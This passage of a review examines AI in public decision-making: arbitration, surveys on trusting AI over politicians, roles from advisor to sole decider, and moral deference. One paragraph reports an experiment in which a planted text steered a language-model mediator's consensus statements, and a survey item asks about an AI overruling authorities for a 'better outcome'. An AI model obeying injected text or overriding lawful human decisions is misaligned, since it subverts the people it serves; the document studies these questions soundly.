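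But applying rules to a dispute still requires evaluative judgment. In the dormant card case, someone had to bear a $60 loss although neither side could show what had happened. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had the same file and rules, yet disagreed about who should bear it. Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. Lawyers treat who bears an unexplained loss and how to read ambiguous terms as questions of law, but the answers express a view about how a company and its customers should share risk. A party who agrees to have an AI apply the contract also agrees, probably without realising it, to let the AI fill such gaps. An AI trained on past awards may fill them as earlier arbitrators did, which Gorer fears could entrench any biases those arbitrators had.

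Participants in the Hamburg experiment accepted much more than this, since they had no contract and let the algorithm decide what was fair. But its standard of fairness came from 506 survey respondents, and it only selected among their answers. If the builder and the residents asked an AI arbitrator whether 300 homes matter more than the wood, it would have no contract to apply and no such survey to draw on, so it would have to supply the standard itself. The losing side would then have to accept the result.

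## Surveys comparing AI with politicians and public officials

People who live under an AI's planning rules may never have agreed to them, unlike the two sides in an arbitration. The evidence on whether the public would accept such an arrangement comes mostly from surveys, and headlines often treat three different survey questions as one: whether people trust a chatbot more than their councillor, whether they think an AI could make better decisions than the council, and whether they think an AI should make those decisions. The same person can answer these questions differently. For example, a resident may think an AI would plan the town better and still want the people who live there to decide.

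In one organisation's surveys from 2025 and 2026, 58% of participants said they trusted their chatbot and about 37% agreed that an AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but under 4% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions.

### The IE University polls

The best-known early figures come from *European Tech Insights 2019*, a survey by IE University in Spain. Researchers asked 2,576 adults from an online panel how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour.

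The question did not mention politicians. The university added them in the title of its press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* repeated the comparison. Someone who said yes could have been imagining an AI that runs the power grid while politicians stay in office. The researchers reasonably thought the result "probably" reflected growing mistrust of politicians, but they gave no figures on trust in politicians to support this.

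The 25% is also hard to reconcile with the results by country, which range from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands and average 29%. Only Portugal is below 25%. The most likely explanation is that the country figures leave out people who skipped the question. About 14% gave no answer to another question in the same survey, and a similar share here would lower the average from 29% to 25%. The national figures are also imprecise because the target was only about 300 respondents per country.

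Two years later, support seemed to have doubled. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)* reports that 51% of Europeans favoured "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving those seats to an AI algorithm that would have access to people's data "to maximise your interests". The university announced this as *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

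The actual proposal was more modest, because it did not say how many seats the algorithm would get, and human members could have kept a large majority. It also combined three proposals, and a respondent might have liked the idea of fewer politicians, an AI in parliament, or the promise that something there would look after her interests. No algorithm could keep that promise to everyone, since the builder's interests conflict with those of the people who walk in the wood. The published results for this question have no "don't know" category, although several other questions in the survey had one, so people without an opinion may have had to choose a side.

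Another result from the same survey suggests that feelings about parliament contributed a lot to the 51% support for giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Respondents read that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans" and then chose between a human and an AI for several decisions about themselves. Only 30% of Europeans chose the AI to approve their welfare payments, and about a third chose it to approve a work visa. At least a fifth of the European respondents must have wanted to give an algorithm seats in parliament but keep a human in charge of their own benefits. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports that Oscar Jonsson, the academic director of the centre that ran the survey, blamed a decades-long decline of belief in democracy. Respondents ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their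 own belief in democracy, which fits Jonsson's explanation, but testing it would require comparing people who trust their politicians with people who don't.

### What the 58% measures

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI, runs regular online surveys called Global Dialogues. In each one, about 1,000 people from around 70 countries answer questions and vote on one another's opinions. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* contains the most quoted result, that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

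*Democracy and AI*, the project's review of 2025, gives the same figure for a different statement, reporting that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. This is probably an error, because the project's other accounts put agreement with nearly the same statement at 37% or 38%. One of these is *How the World Lives with AI*, its summary of the year's surveys.

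The 58% is most likely the share of people who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, whatever they think of politicians. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants rated how far they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and rated other people and institutions in the same way, which suggests that nobody had to choose between chatbots and politicians. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an article on the May 2025 survey, reports that 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials to act in their best interests. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figures.

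The difference matters because two separate ratings do not show how many people trust one more than the other. The share of participants who trusted their chatbot but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30% (58 − 28), if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. Some people will also have trusted both but the chatbot more, or distrusted both but the chatbot less. The figure claimed in the index could therefore be too high or too low. The ratings do support the claim that about twice as many participants trusted their chatbot as trusted elected officials.

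Even a comparison of trust to act in a person's best interests is uneven, because a representative has to decide between people whose interests conflict. A councillor voting on whether to clear a wood for housing must act against the interests of either the families who need homes or the people who walk there. A chatbot can help both groups in separate conversations because it does not have to decide between them. If it had to, some of the people who now trust it would presumably stop trusting it.

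The score also depends on how poorly people rate politicians. In the sixth survey, which the project describes in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, family doctors ranked above chatbots, while elected representatives, civil servants and social media platforms came last. The project suspects that people are responding to chatbots' reliability and responsiveness, not necessarily handing over moral authority. Its figures on companies fit that reading. Over the year, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Companies can change their chatbots whenever they like, so people thinking about who would hold power if chatbots governed would have good reason to rate the two similarly.

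### Whether an AI could decide better

Participants were judging competence when 37% or 38% of them agreed that an AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

Americans are much less impressed by AI when they compare it with professionals. The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how capable AI is now at various tasks compared with people who do them for a living. Each respondent rated a random selection of the tasks.

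| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 14% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% | 18% |
| Writing legislation | 12% | 16% | 47% | 25% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% | 23% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 12% | 58% | 19% |

Respondents did not expect much improvement over the next ten years either. 17% thought AI would be better than professionals at writing legislation by then, and 13% thought it would be better at making complex ethical decisions.

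The gap between 37% and 12% has several possible causes. The Global Dialogues participants were younger and came from many countries. They also compared the AI with their own government, which they may have a low opinion of, while the other survey's phrase "people who do these things professionally" suggests competent people. The tasks differ too, because writing legislation could mean the skilled work of drafting clauses, whereas deciding on someone's behalf includes choosing what the law should achieve. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a person can think that AI writes worse laws than a competent legislator but would do better than her current legislators.

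More Americans trust AI with ethics than think it better than a professional. In the same YouGov survey, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all. Trust was higher for making unbiased decisions (32%) and for providing accurate information (47%). This pattern resembles the preference Nyilasy and colleagues found for limiting AI to the factual parts of a job, although fewer than half of respondents trusted AI even to provide accurate information.

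### Whether an AI should decide

Few people want an AI in charge when they can choose something else. In the ninth Global Dialogue, published in 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Yet according to the project's report on the survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, about ten times the share who chose to have an AI decide.

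Only 3.7% of participants wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, and only 8.4% wanted a human to. Most seem to have objected to losing their own say, whether to an AI or a human. Of the about 12% who did want to delegate, nearly a third preferred an AI. The survey is weaker evidence about AI government than the 3.7% suggests, because national governments can't put every planning rule to the whole population, and in practice the alternative to an AI is usually a human representative.

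When participants considered cases in which AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The premise may have meant little to them, since it is unclear what would make a rule about woods and homes "accurate". Or they may have taken it to mean that the AI would be right about the facts, but thought this did not entitle it to choose. One of the most widely shared explanations in the survey supports this reading. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected. These respondents treated an AI's lack of a personal stake as a reason to deny it power, though the same lack seemed to count in its favor as a checker of companies' ethics.

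Still, about a third of participants did not rule out an AI that sets everyone's rules. Participants were more willing to let an AI apply rules than shape new ones. While 33.0% said they would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person, only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by an AI.

Respondents welcomed help from AI, sometimes more than help from people. When asked what kind of assistance they wanted with decisions about local taxes or resources, 47.8% chose an AI and 28.0% chose people. They preferred to make the final decision themselves, although an AI that explains the issues may influence what they decide. The public seems to feel similarly about politicians who use AI. According to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article on surveys from the UK and Japan, people are open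 to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to machines.

*Democracy and AI* reports a much less cautious result from an earlier Global Dialogue, in which 28% of participants agreed that an AI should overrule authorities or set aside established rules when it calculates "a better outcome". Taken literally, this would allow an AI to overturn a lawful council vote on the wood because its calculation favoured the homes. Some participants may have had such a case in mind, while others may have pictured an ambulance's navigation system ignoring a road closure. The words "better outcome" could also easily suggest that the AI would be right.

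American surveys find strong opposition to letting AI decide. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 US adults what they would never trust AI to do, even in principle. Of these, 63% ruled out political decisions, and 68% would never let AI act on their behalf without reviewing each action. More than a third ruled out even travel planning or sports officiating, so part of the 63% reflects distrust of AI for any task rather than a particular objection to AI in government.

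Few Americans also want AI alone to make the decisions that officials and companies make about individuals. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45–54% said AI should have no part in it. More people accepted AI as an assistant than as the sole decision-maker, with 34% accepting it for hiring and 26% for parole. All five decisions mix facts with values and could seriously harm the person affected, so the results do not show whether people object to an AI's values or only to its power.

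### Why the results differ so much

Much of the variation seems to depend on whether respondents could choose a smaller role for AI. When respondents can only answer for or against, those who want some AI involvement may support a larger role than they want.

| Survey | What the AI would do | Smaller role on offer? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 | Take some seats in parliament | No | 51% |
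| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | Override rules or authorities for a better outcome | No | 28% |
| IE University, 2019 | Make important decisions about running the country | No | 25% |
| YouGov, 2025 | Make decisions or take actions | No | 18% |
| Rutgers University, 2026 | Make the final call on hiring, loans, parole and similar decisions | Yes | Under 10% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | Make community decisions | Yes | 3.7% |

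Support for an AI that decides alone was below 10% in the two surveys that also let respondents choose a smaller role for AI, and at least 18% in the four that did not. The available answers may therefore affect support, which would explain why a third of people seem open to rule by AI in one survey and almost nobody does in another, without any change in opinion. But the surveys also differ in subject, country and year, so the table is suggestive at best. Experiments that vary the AI's share of a single policy decision can test this explanation more directly.

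Anger at politicians can raise the figures for AI whenever a question mentions them. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% of participants said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. Someone who feels that way may agree that an AI could do better than her representatives as a way to complain about them. Questions that compare trust in AI with trust in politicians are especially vulnerable to this, because a scandal in parliament could increase AI's lead without improving anyone's opinion of AI. The questions about what an AI should do are less affected, except for the one about parliamentary seats, which involved removing some politicians.

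The Collective Intelligence Project's samples probably inflate support for AI. The Project recruits participants through Prolific, the survey website that also supplied raters for several of the experiments on moral advice. It calls them a representative sample of the globe in its index, but in its account of the ninth survey it says that they need reliable internet access and are mostly urban and digitally engaged, and that 67% are under 35. Younger people were more supportive in the 2021 European survey, where about 60% of those aged 25 to 34 favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 were against. In a later IE University survey, 34% of Europeans aged 18 to 34 said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to a press release that India Education Diary reprinted as *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*.

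The same bias makes the 3.7% stronger evidence that few people want an AI to make community decisions. If young, online participants are more enthusiastic about AI than the general public, older people who rarely use it are presumably even less likely to want this. The 58% is less convincing, because a survey of all adults would probably find a lower figure.

Country differences are larger than most differences between age groups. In 2021, support for algorithms in parliament was 75% in China, 66% in Spain, 40% in the United States and 31% in the UK, with the same question wording in each country. A 2020 report from the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance found a similar divide before chatbots were common. In North America, 47% of people worried that automated decision-making would be harmful, compared with 11% in East Asia. An average over 70 countries therefore depends heavily on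 how many participants come from each region, and a result from the United States is weak evidence about opinion in China. Distrust of politicians doesn't explain these differences by itself, unless Spaniards distrust their politicians far more than the British do.

### Changes over time

The rise from 25% in 2019 to 51% in 2021 does not show a trend, because the university changed the question, the countries and the panel between the two surveys. The figure was 31% in both surveys in the UK, 43% and then 44% in the Netherlands, and 26% and then 66% in Spain. A general shift in European opinion should have appeared in all three countries, although the new wording could have hidden it in some.

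Later surveys in the series do not show whether opinion has changed, because the researchers write new questions every year. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* found that 90.3% of Europeans would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. This does not necessarily mean that enthusiasm for AI has collapsed since the 51% result, because that question was about members of parliament, who do not give people orders every day as a boss does.

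The Global Dialogues surveys repeatedly ask whether AI could make better decisions than representatives. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly with each survey between March and August 2025, while *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that it held steady. The published figures fit the second description better: 38% in May 2025, 38% in August 2025 and 36.6% in the report on the ninth survey. With about 1,000 people in each sample, a difference of less than about four percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. Agreement has therefore been roughly flat, at least among the kind of people who join these surveys.

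Rutgers University ran comparable surveys of US adults in late 2024 and the summer of 2026. The share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, but the share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest barely changed, ending at 46%. Use also grew faster than trust in the Quinnipiac polls. Neither series shows whether Americans have become more or less willing to let AI make decisions. When YouGov asked people how their trust in AI had changed over the past year, 25% said it had fallen and 21% said it had risen, but people's memories of such changes are less reliable than repeated surveys.

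Average confidence barely changed between the Rutgers surveys, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. In both surveys, the more confident party was the one that held the White House at the time. This surprised the researchers, and the data do not show why it happened. Some Americans may have been judging the people in charge of AI as much as the technology.

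## How large a role in policymaking people would give AI

Unlike most surveys, an experiment can describe the same policy decision to everyone and vary only the AI's role. The evidence so far suggests that people mostly accept an AI that advises politicians and object to one that replaces them. Their views on roles in between, such as mediating a debate or holding a quarter of the vote, are harder to establish.

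### Six roles for an AI

| Role | What the AI might do about the wood | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Estimate how many of the 300 homes local families could afford | The council |
| Drafting | Write three plans for the site | The council |
| Mediating | Write a statement that both sides might support | The residents or the council |
| Voting as a delegate | Cast a resident's vote in a local referendum, using what it knows about her views | The delegates, unless residents overrule them |
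| Holding a share | Cast a quarter of the votes on the council | The councillors and the AI together |
| Deciding alone | Approve or refuse the homes | The AI |

An AI can influence a policy even when people make the final choice. If a council chooses from three plans written by an AI, it can't choose a plan the AI left out. An AI that only provides information can also affect the vote, for example by omitting an endangered species from its report.

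Some parliaments have begun to try AI in smaller roles. In 2021, the Finnish parliament held an experimental hearing at which the language model GPT-3 simulated expert testimony (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025, *Democracy by algorithm?*). The public seems to mind this kind of use least. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that people tend to support AI that adds to what humans can do and to distrust AI that replaces human judgment.

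### Politicians, an algorithm or both

A government is legitimate in the eyes of its people if they regard it as proper and deserving of support. Political scientists often divide this legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy depends on who is heard, throughput legitimacy on how decisions are made, and output legitimacy on the results. A council that ignored residents but followed its own rules and produced an excellent plan would have low input legitimacy and high throughput and output legitimacy.

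Starke and Lünich used this division in an experiment in Germany. König cites the experiment as evidence of considerable scepticism about AI in politics. In April 2019, 572 volunteers from an online panel read about how the European Union sets its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in the third the AI made proposals and politicians decided whether to pass them. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so the budget could not explain differences in the ratings. The table shows how ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed from those for the version in which politicians decided alone.

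| What respondents rated | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| Chance of achieving the EU's goals (output) | −0.22 | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | −0.35 | No significant difference |

Respondents rated the AI that decided alone below the politicians on every measure, including results, where the researchers had expected it to do better. When politicians kept the final choice, the AI's involvement significantly lowered only input legitimacy, even though the same elected politicians were in charge. Respondents may have felt that proposals from an algorithm left less room for proposals from citizens. Even the version without AI scored only 1.90 for input, so respondents did not think citizens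 had much influence to begin with.

The description of the AI may have contributed to its poor ratings. Respondents were told that the system would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but not what would count as optimal. More data can help forecast what a new railway would achieve, but respondents could not know how the AI would decide whether the railway matters more than cleaner rivers.

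The experiment's volunteers were also not representative of Germans (59% had a university-level education), and they took part more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Some seem to have missed or disbelieved what they read. Those who read that the AI decided alone still rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5, on average. People who fully accepted that politicians had no part in the decision might have objected more strongly.

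### A quarter of the vote

The idea of giving an AI a fixed share of a decision comes from three studies in the UK. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues, 2024) found that people wanted an AI to have much less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to give advice, but did not want to exclude it altogether. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports that team's finding that more than 60% would approve of a model in which the AI has 25% of the weight and politicians have 75%.

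A quarter of the weight could give an AI a lot of power, depending on how the system works. Suppose a council has 100 votes, with 25 cast by the AI and one each by 75 councillors. A plan needs 51 votes to pass, so it needs only 26 councillors if the AI supports it, but 51 if the AI opposes it. The AI would therefore decide any question on which the councillors were fairly evenly divided, and these are often the most controversial questions.

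If the weight instead applies to an average, the AI's influence is smaller and easier to see. If the councillors want 100 homes and the AI recommends 300, a 25% weight for the AI gives 150. This is similar to how psychologists measure the weight people put on advice, and 0.25 is slightly less than people typically give to advice from another person. Respondents who approved of the 25% model may have had this kind of averaging in mind, or may just have thought a quarter sounded small.

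Someone who approves of giving AI a 25% share might still prefer to give it none. The result shows that a majority would tolerate a limited formal role for AI, which fits the team's broader finding that people want humans to have most of the weight.

Haesevoets and colleagues also found that people thought AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Similarly, some political scientists accept algorithms that help governments choose the means to an agreed goal, but think it dangerous to let them set the goal. But respondents may care more about keeping control of ideological decisions because people disagree most about them, regardless of the kind of judgment they require.

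### Trust in government

Pickering and colleagues asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and about "AI or robots" that make decisions instead of them. People in both countries were cautious about either use but preferred AI that helps. In the UK, 80% opposed letting AI replace politicians' decisions, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, a press release on the study. Only the question about replacement used the word "robots", which may have put some people off.

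Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.5, so people who liked one use tended to like the other. But many who accepted AI help with decisions must have opposed letting AI make them.

Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were more accepting of AI in parliament, which fits poorly with the idea that people turn to AI mainly because they are fed up with politicians. König likewise found that populists, who are often hostile to the political establishment, appeared to oppose AI in political decision-making. According to Pickering and colleagues, König's work also showed that support was higher among people who judge democracy by its results and lower among those who value participation or liberal institutions.

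A likely explanation is that people expect the government to choose and run the AI. A voter who thinks her ministers are corrupt has little reason to trust an AI system they bought. She may still say in a survey that a chatbot would do better than they do.

### A delegate for every citizen

In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn her political views and could vote for her on individual policies, far more often than most people have time to vote themselves. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors, including Hidalgo, tested whether language models could do this, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had seen pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers trained six models on some of these choices and had them predict others.

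The models predicted people's choices correctly about 70–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where that rule doesn't apply. But the models sometimes changed their prediction when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

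An accuracy of about 75% would affect elections in a predictable way. If 60% of residents want to keep the wood and every delegate has a 75% chance of voting correctly, the expected vote for keeping it is

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

The right side still wins, though by a smaller margin, as long as the delegates make mistakes equally often for everyone. But in Brazil, predictions were more accurate for younger, more liberal and more educated participants. If older residents mostly wanted to keep the wood, their delegates' extra mistakes could make them lose a close vote.

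An AI delegate that works properly only predicts its owner's evaluative judgments and does not replace them with its own. The difference blurs on subjects the owner has never thought about, because she has no opinion to predict and the delegate's vote may be the only view she ever has. Gudiño-Rosero warns of "political deskilling", in which citizens who trust their delegates stop trying to understand what they are voting for. They would keep the right to overrule their delegates but might no longer know when to use it.

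The Brazilian experiment tested the models' abilities but not participants' willingness to let the models vote. The closest evidence on willingness comes from IE University, which found that about a third of younger Europeans would trust an AI app to vote for them. The respondents were not told how often such an app would get their vote wrong.

### AI as a mediator

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. People write their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts a statement that the group might agree on. They criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. They also kept the final choice, since they could reject any statement and none of the statements were binding.

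People who only hear about such a process are less enthusiastic. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas to match the adult population. Each read descriptions of six tasks in organised political discussions, three assigned to a human and three to an AI. When an AI had the task, people were slightly less interested in taking part (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected a slightly worse discussion (by about 0.22). People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no such reluctance, so using AI could keep sceptics away and leave mostly its supporters in the discussion.

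Reactions to particular tasks partly fit the distinction between facts and values. People rated AI fact-checkers about the same as human ones, even though AI was not especially reliable at fact-checking. They were more reluctant to let an AI summarise contributions or highlight arguments, which is much closer to what the Habermas Machine does. Summarising the debate about the wood means deciding which complaints to include, and that involves judging what matters.

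The two studies can both be right, because Tessler's participants had used the Habermas Machine, while the Germans had only read about a similar system. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive, but point out that people have to decide whether to join a discussion before they have used the system. Tessler's participants had also agreed to take part, so people put off by the idea were less likely to be among them.

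Experience with AI in one setting may not affect people's views on its use in politics. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, from King's College London, describes an experiment in which people worked under either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". Weeks later, the researchers asked for their views on using AI in public policy. Working under the algorithm made no difference to these views, whether the experience had been good or bad, but reading expert commentary did change them.

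An AI mediator can influence a decision even if it has no vote. Gudiño-Rosero had language models write statements of a group's consensus, using opinions from a British deliberation experiment in 2023. He then planted one text that tried to push the model towards a particular conclusion. Among statements that had originally taken no clear side because opinions were balanced, an attack in favour of the proposal turned 79% into agreement. Defences reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it. These figures come mainly from a fairly small model, and a stronger one might resist better. If people approved a manipulated statement, they would formally make the final choice, but somebody else would have steered it.

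### Accepting a decision after losing

Democracy depends on what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent. Its 181 US participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. The researchers then told each participant that the majority had voted the other way. They simulated this majority so that everyone would experience losing.

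Participants received one, both or neither of two experimental treatments. In one, they began by talking to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. In the other, they explored a chart of other people that showed a model's prediction of how strongly each person would support the proposal. They could click on a person to hear recordings of the experiences behind that person's views.

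Among people who had not done the interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it (0.34), though not significantly so at the 5% level. They did not change their minds about the policies. The interview had little effect on most measures but made people feel more heard.

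The chart helped much less if people had also done the interview: the study's estimates imply that it then raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested in the process and took defeat harder. If so, asking citizens for their views at length could make losing worse, even when the process also shows them why others disagree. Each group had only 42 to 48 people, so the result needs testing again.

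The study provides evidence about whether people accept other people's votes when AI plays a supporting role. Participants believed that a human majority had made the final choice. No version of the experiment had an AI make the choice, or had a human conduct the interviews or prepare the chart. The increase in trust may have come from hearing other people explain themselves, in which case a good radio programme might have had the same effect. It is still unknown whether the losing side would accept an AI's own ruling on the minimum wage.

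### AI candidates and an AI minister

Elections offer a test of stated support, because voters have occasionally been able to vote for an AI, or at least for a human who promised to rely on one. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, an "AI Mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018, according to Gudiño-Rosero. In 2022 the figure fell 87% to 516. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", with an avatar that answered voters' questions, and received 179 votes.

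These totals are far below what surveys might suggest. In a 2021 IE University survey, for example, 31% of British respondents favoured giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. But most candidates without a large party get few votes, and people may have ignored AI Steve for the same reasons they ignore other independents. A fair test would compare him with a similar candidate who did not mention AI. The elections do show that any enthusiasm for AI government was too weak to overcome the usual disadvantages of an outsider. In Tama City, the novelty also seems to have worn off.

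Governments can give an AI a title without asking voters. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services website, as minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and free them from corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so legal authority remained with a human. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested in parliament when Diella's avatar gave a speech.

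Their protest is weak evidence of public opinion, since an opposition has its own reasons to attack a prime minister's project. The job Rama announced is also a fairly favourable case for AI. Choosing between bids under published criteria is close to checking compliance with a rule, and people are more willing to let a machine do that than choose the rule. An AI minister that decided whether Albania should spend money on roads or hospitals would have needed a very different kind of public consent.

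## Whether relying on others for moral judgment differs from relying on them for facts

People seem more willing to let a machine apply a rule than choose one. Whether they have good reason for this depends partly on an older question, whether relying on other people for moral judgments differs from relying on them for facts. It is normal for a patient to take 20 milligrams of a drug on her doctor's word, even if she has no idea why the dose isn't 40. But if she comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a friend said so, and can't explain what is wrong with it, many philosophers think this belief is defective in a way that her belief about the dose is not. Others think the difference between the two cases has nothing to do with morality.

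Moral testimony is a person's statement that something is right or wrong, which someone else takes as grounds for believing it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls it "pure" when it comes without reasons, as when a friend says only that eating animals is wrong. Other things being equal, it is fine to trust the friend on whether animals can suffer, or to hear her reasons and weigh them. The dispute is about whether it is also fine to believe that eating animals is wrong just because she says so.

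Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath, who wrote *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), distinguishes pure from impure moral deference in a podcast interview, Pierson and Gibert's *Sarah McGrath*. Her example of impure deference is a student who accepts her history professor's view that one particular Nazi was the worst of all, but only because the professor knows more about what each of them did. In pure deference, both people have the same information, and one adopts the other's view because she thinks the other has better moral judgment. The councillor defers impurely if she accepts a chatbot's verdict on the wood because it has read the wildlife surveys and she hasn't. If she has read them all, still thinks the homes matter more, and gives up that view because the chatbot disagrees, her deference is pure.

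If morality had no right answers, it would be easy to explain why deferring to others on moral questions seems odd, since nobody could know the answers better than anyone else. Taking a friend's word on whether eating meat is wrong would be like deciding to enjoy a dish because she does. McGrath points out that this view can't explain why ordinary people find moral deference odd, because they argue about questions such as abortion as if there were a right answer. Hills adds that someone who rejected moral truth and justified moral belief altogether ought to stop making moral judgments, whereas people who distrust moral testimony want to make up their own minds.

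### Understanding why something is wrong

Hills's own explanation, first set out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that a person can know that something is wrong without understanding why. She treats understanding as a set of abilities. A councillor who understands why clearing the wood would be wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason (say, that poorer residents have nowhere else to walk) and supply the reason when given only the conclusion. She can also do both for a similar case, such as a plan to build on a playing field.

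A councillor who has only the chatbot's verdict may know that the wood should stay, but she will have to ask again about the playing field. The chatbot cannot simply give her the abilities she needs to judge such cases herself, because people mostly acquire them through practice, the way they learn to swim.

Hills also thinks that understanding affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives it only because someone told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make it right, so on her account his action lacks moral worth.

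In 2009 she concluded that adults have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts". In her 2013 paper she takes the milder view that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same. Similarly, a person with poor moral judgment may do better to find a reliable adviser and follow the advice.

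Howell (2014) argues in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that the problem with relying on others for moral judgment concerns character. Someone who took her moral answers from a reliable outside source could know what was right and do it, yet her judgment might have no connection to her feelings, her motives or the rest of her beliefs. She might not care about the needy even though she knows she should help them. Hills replies that a person can also "just see" that something is right without caring much, and that a true belief taken on trust could be the first step towards caring.

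People value understanding in medicine too, but a patient can leave the understanding to her doctor and still get the full benefit of a drug. If Hills is right about moral worth, people cannot leave moral understanding to an adviser in the same way, because part of its value lies in acting on reasons they grasp themselves. Moral testimony differs from factual testimony in this respect, but that does not show that deferring makes people worse off, since they may not have understood the matter beforehand either. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, likewise argues that relying on testimony may often be less than ideal without being in any way bad.

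### Ordinary advice and the risk of doing wrong

Most people occasionally take moral advice, and doing so rarely looks like a defect. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) starts from such cases. In one, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's parents, who have less money than Tom's, have offered to pay less than half the cost, and the couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for more. They may already know that Tom's parents would happily pay. They need someone else's judgment about fairness because they would profit from one of the answers and don't trust themselves. Thinking further might even do harm, because a person with an interest in the answer can reason her way out of good advice.

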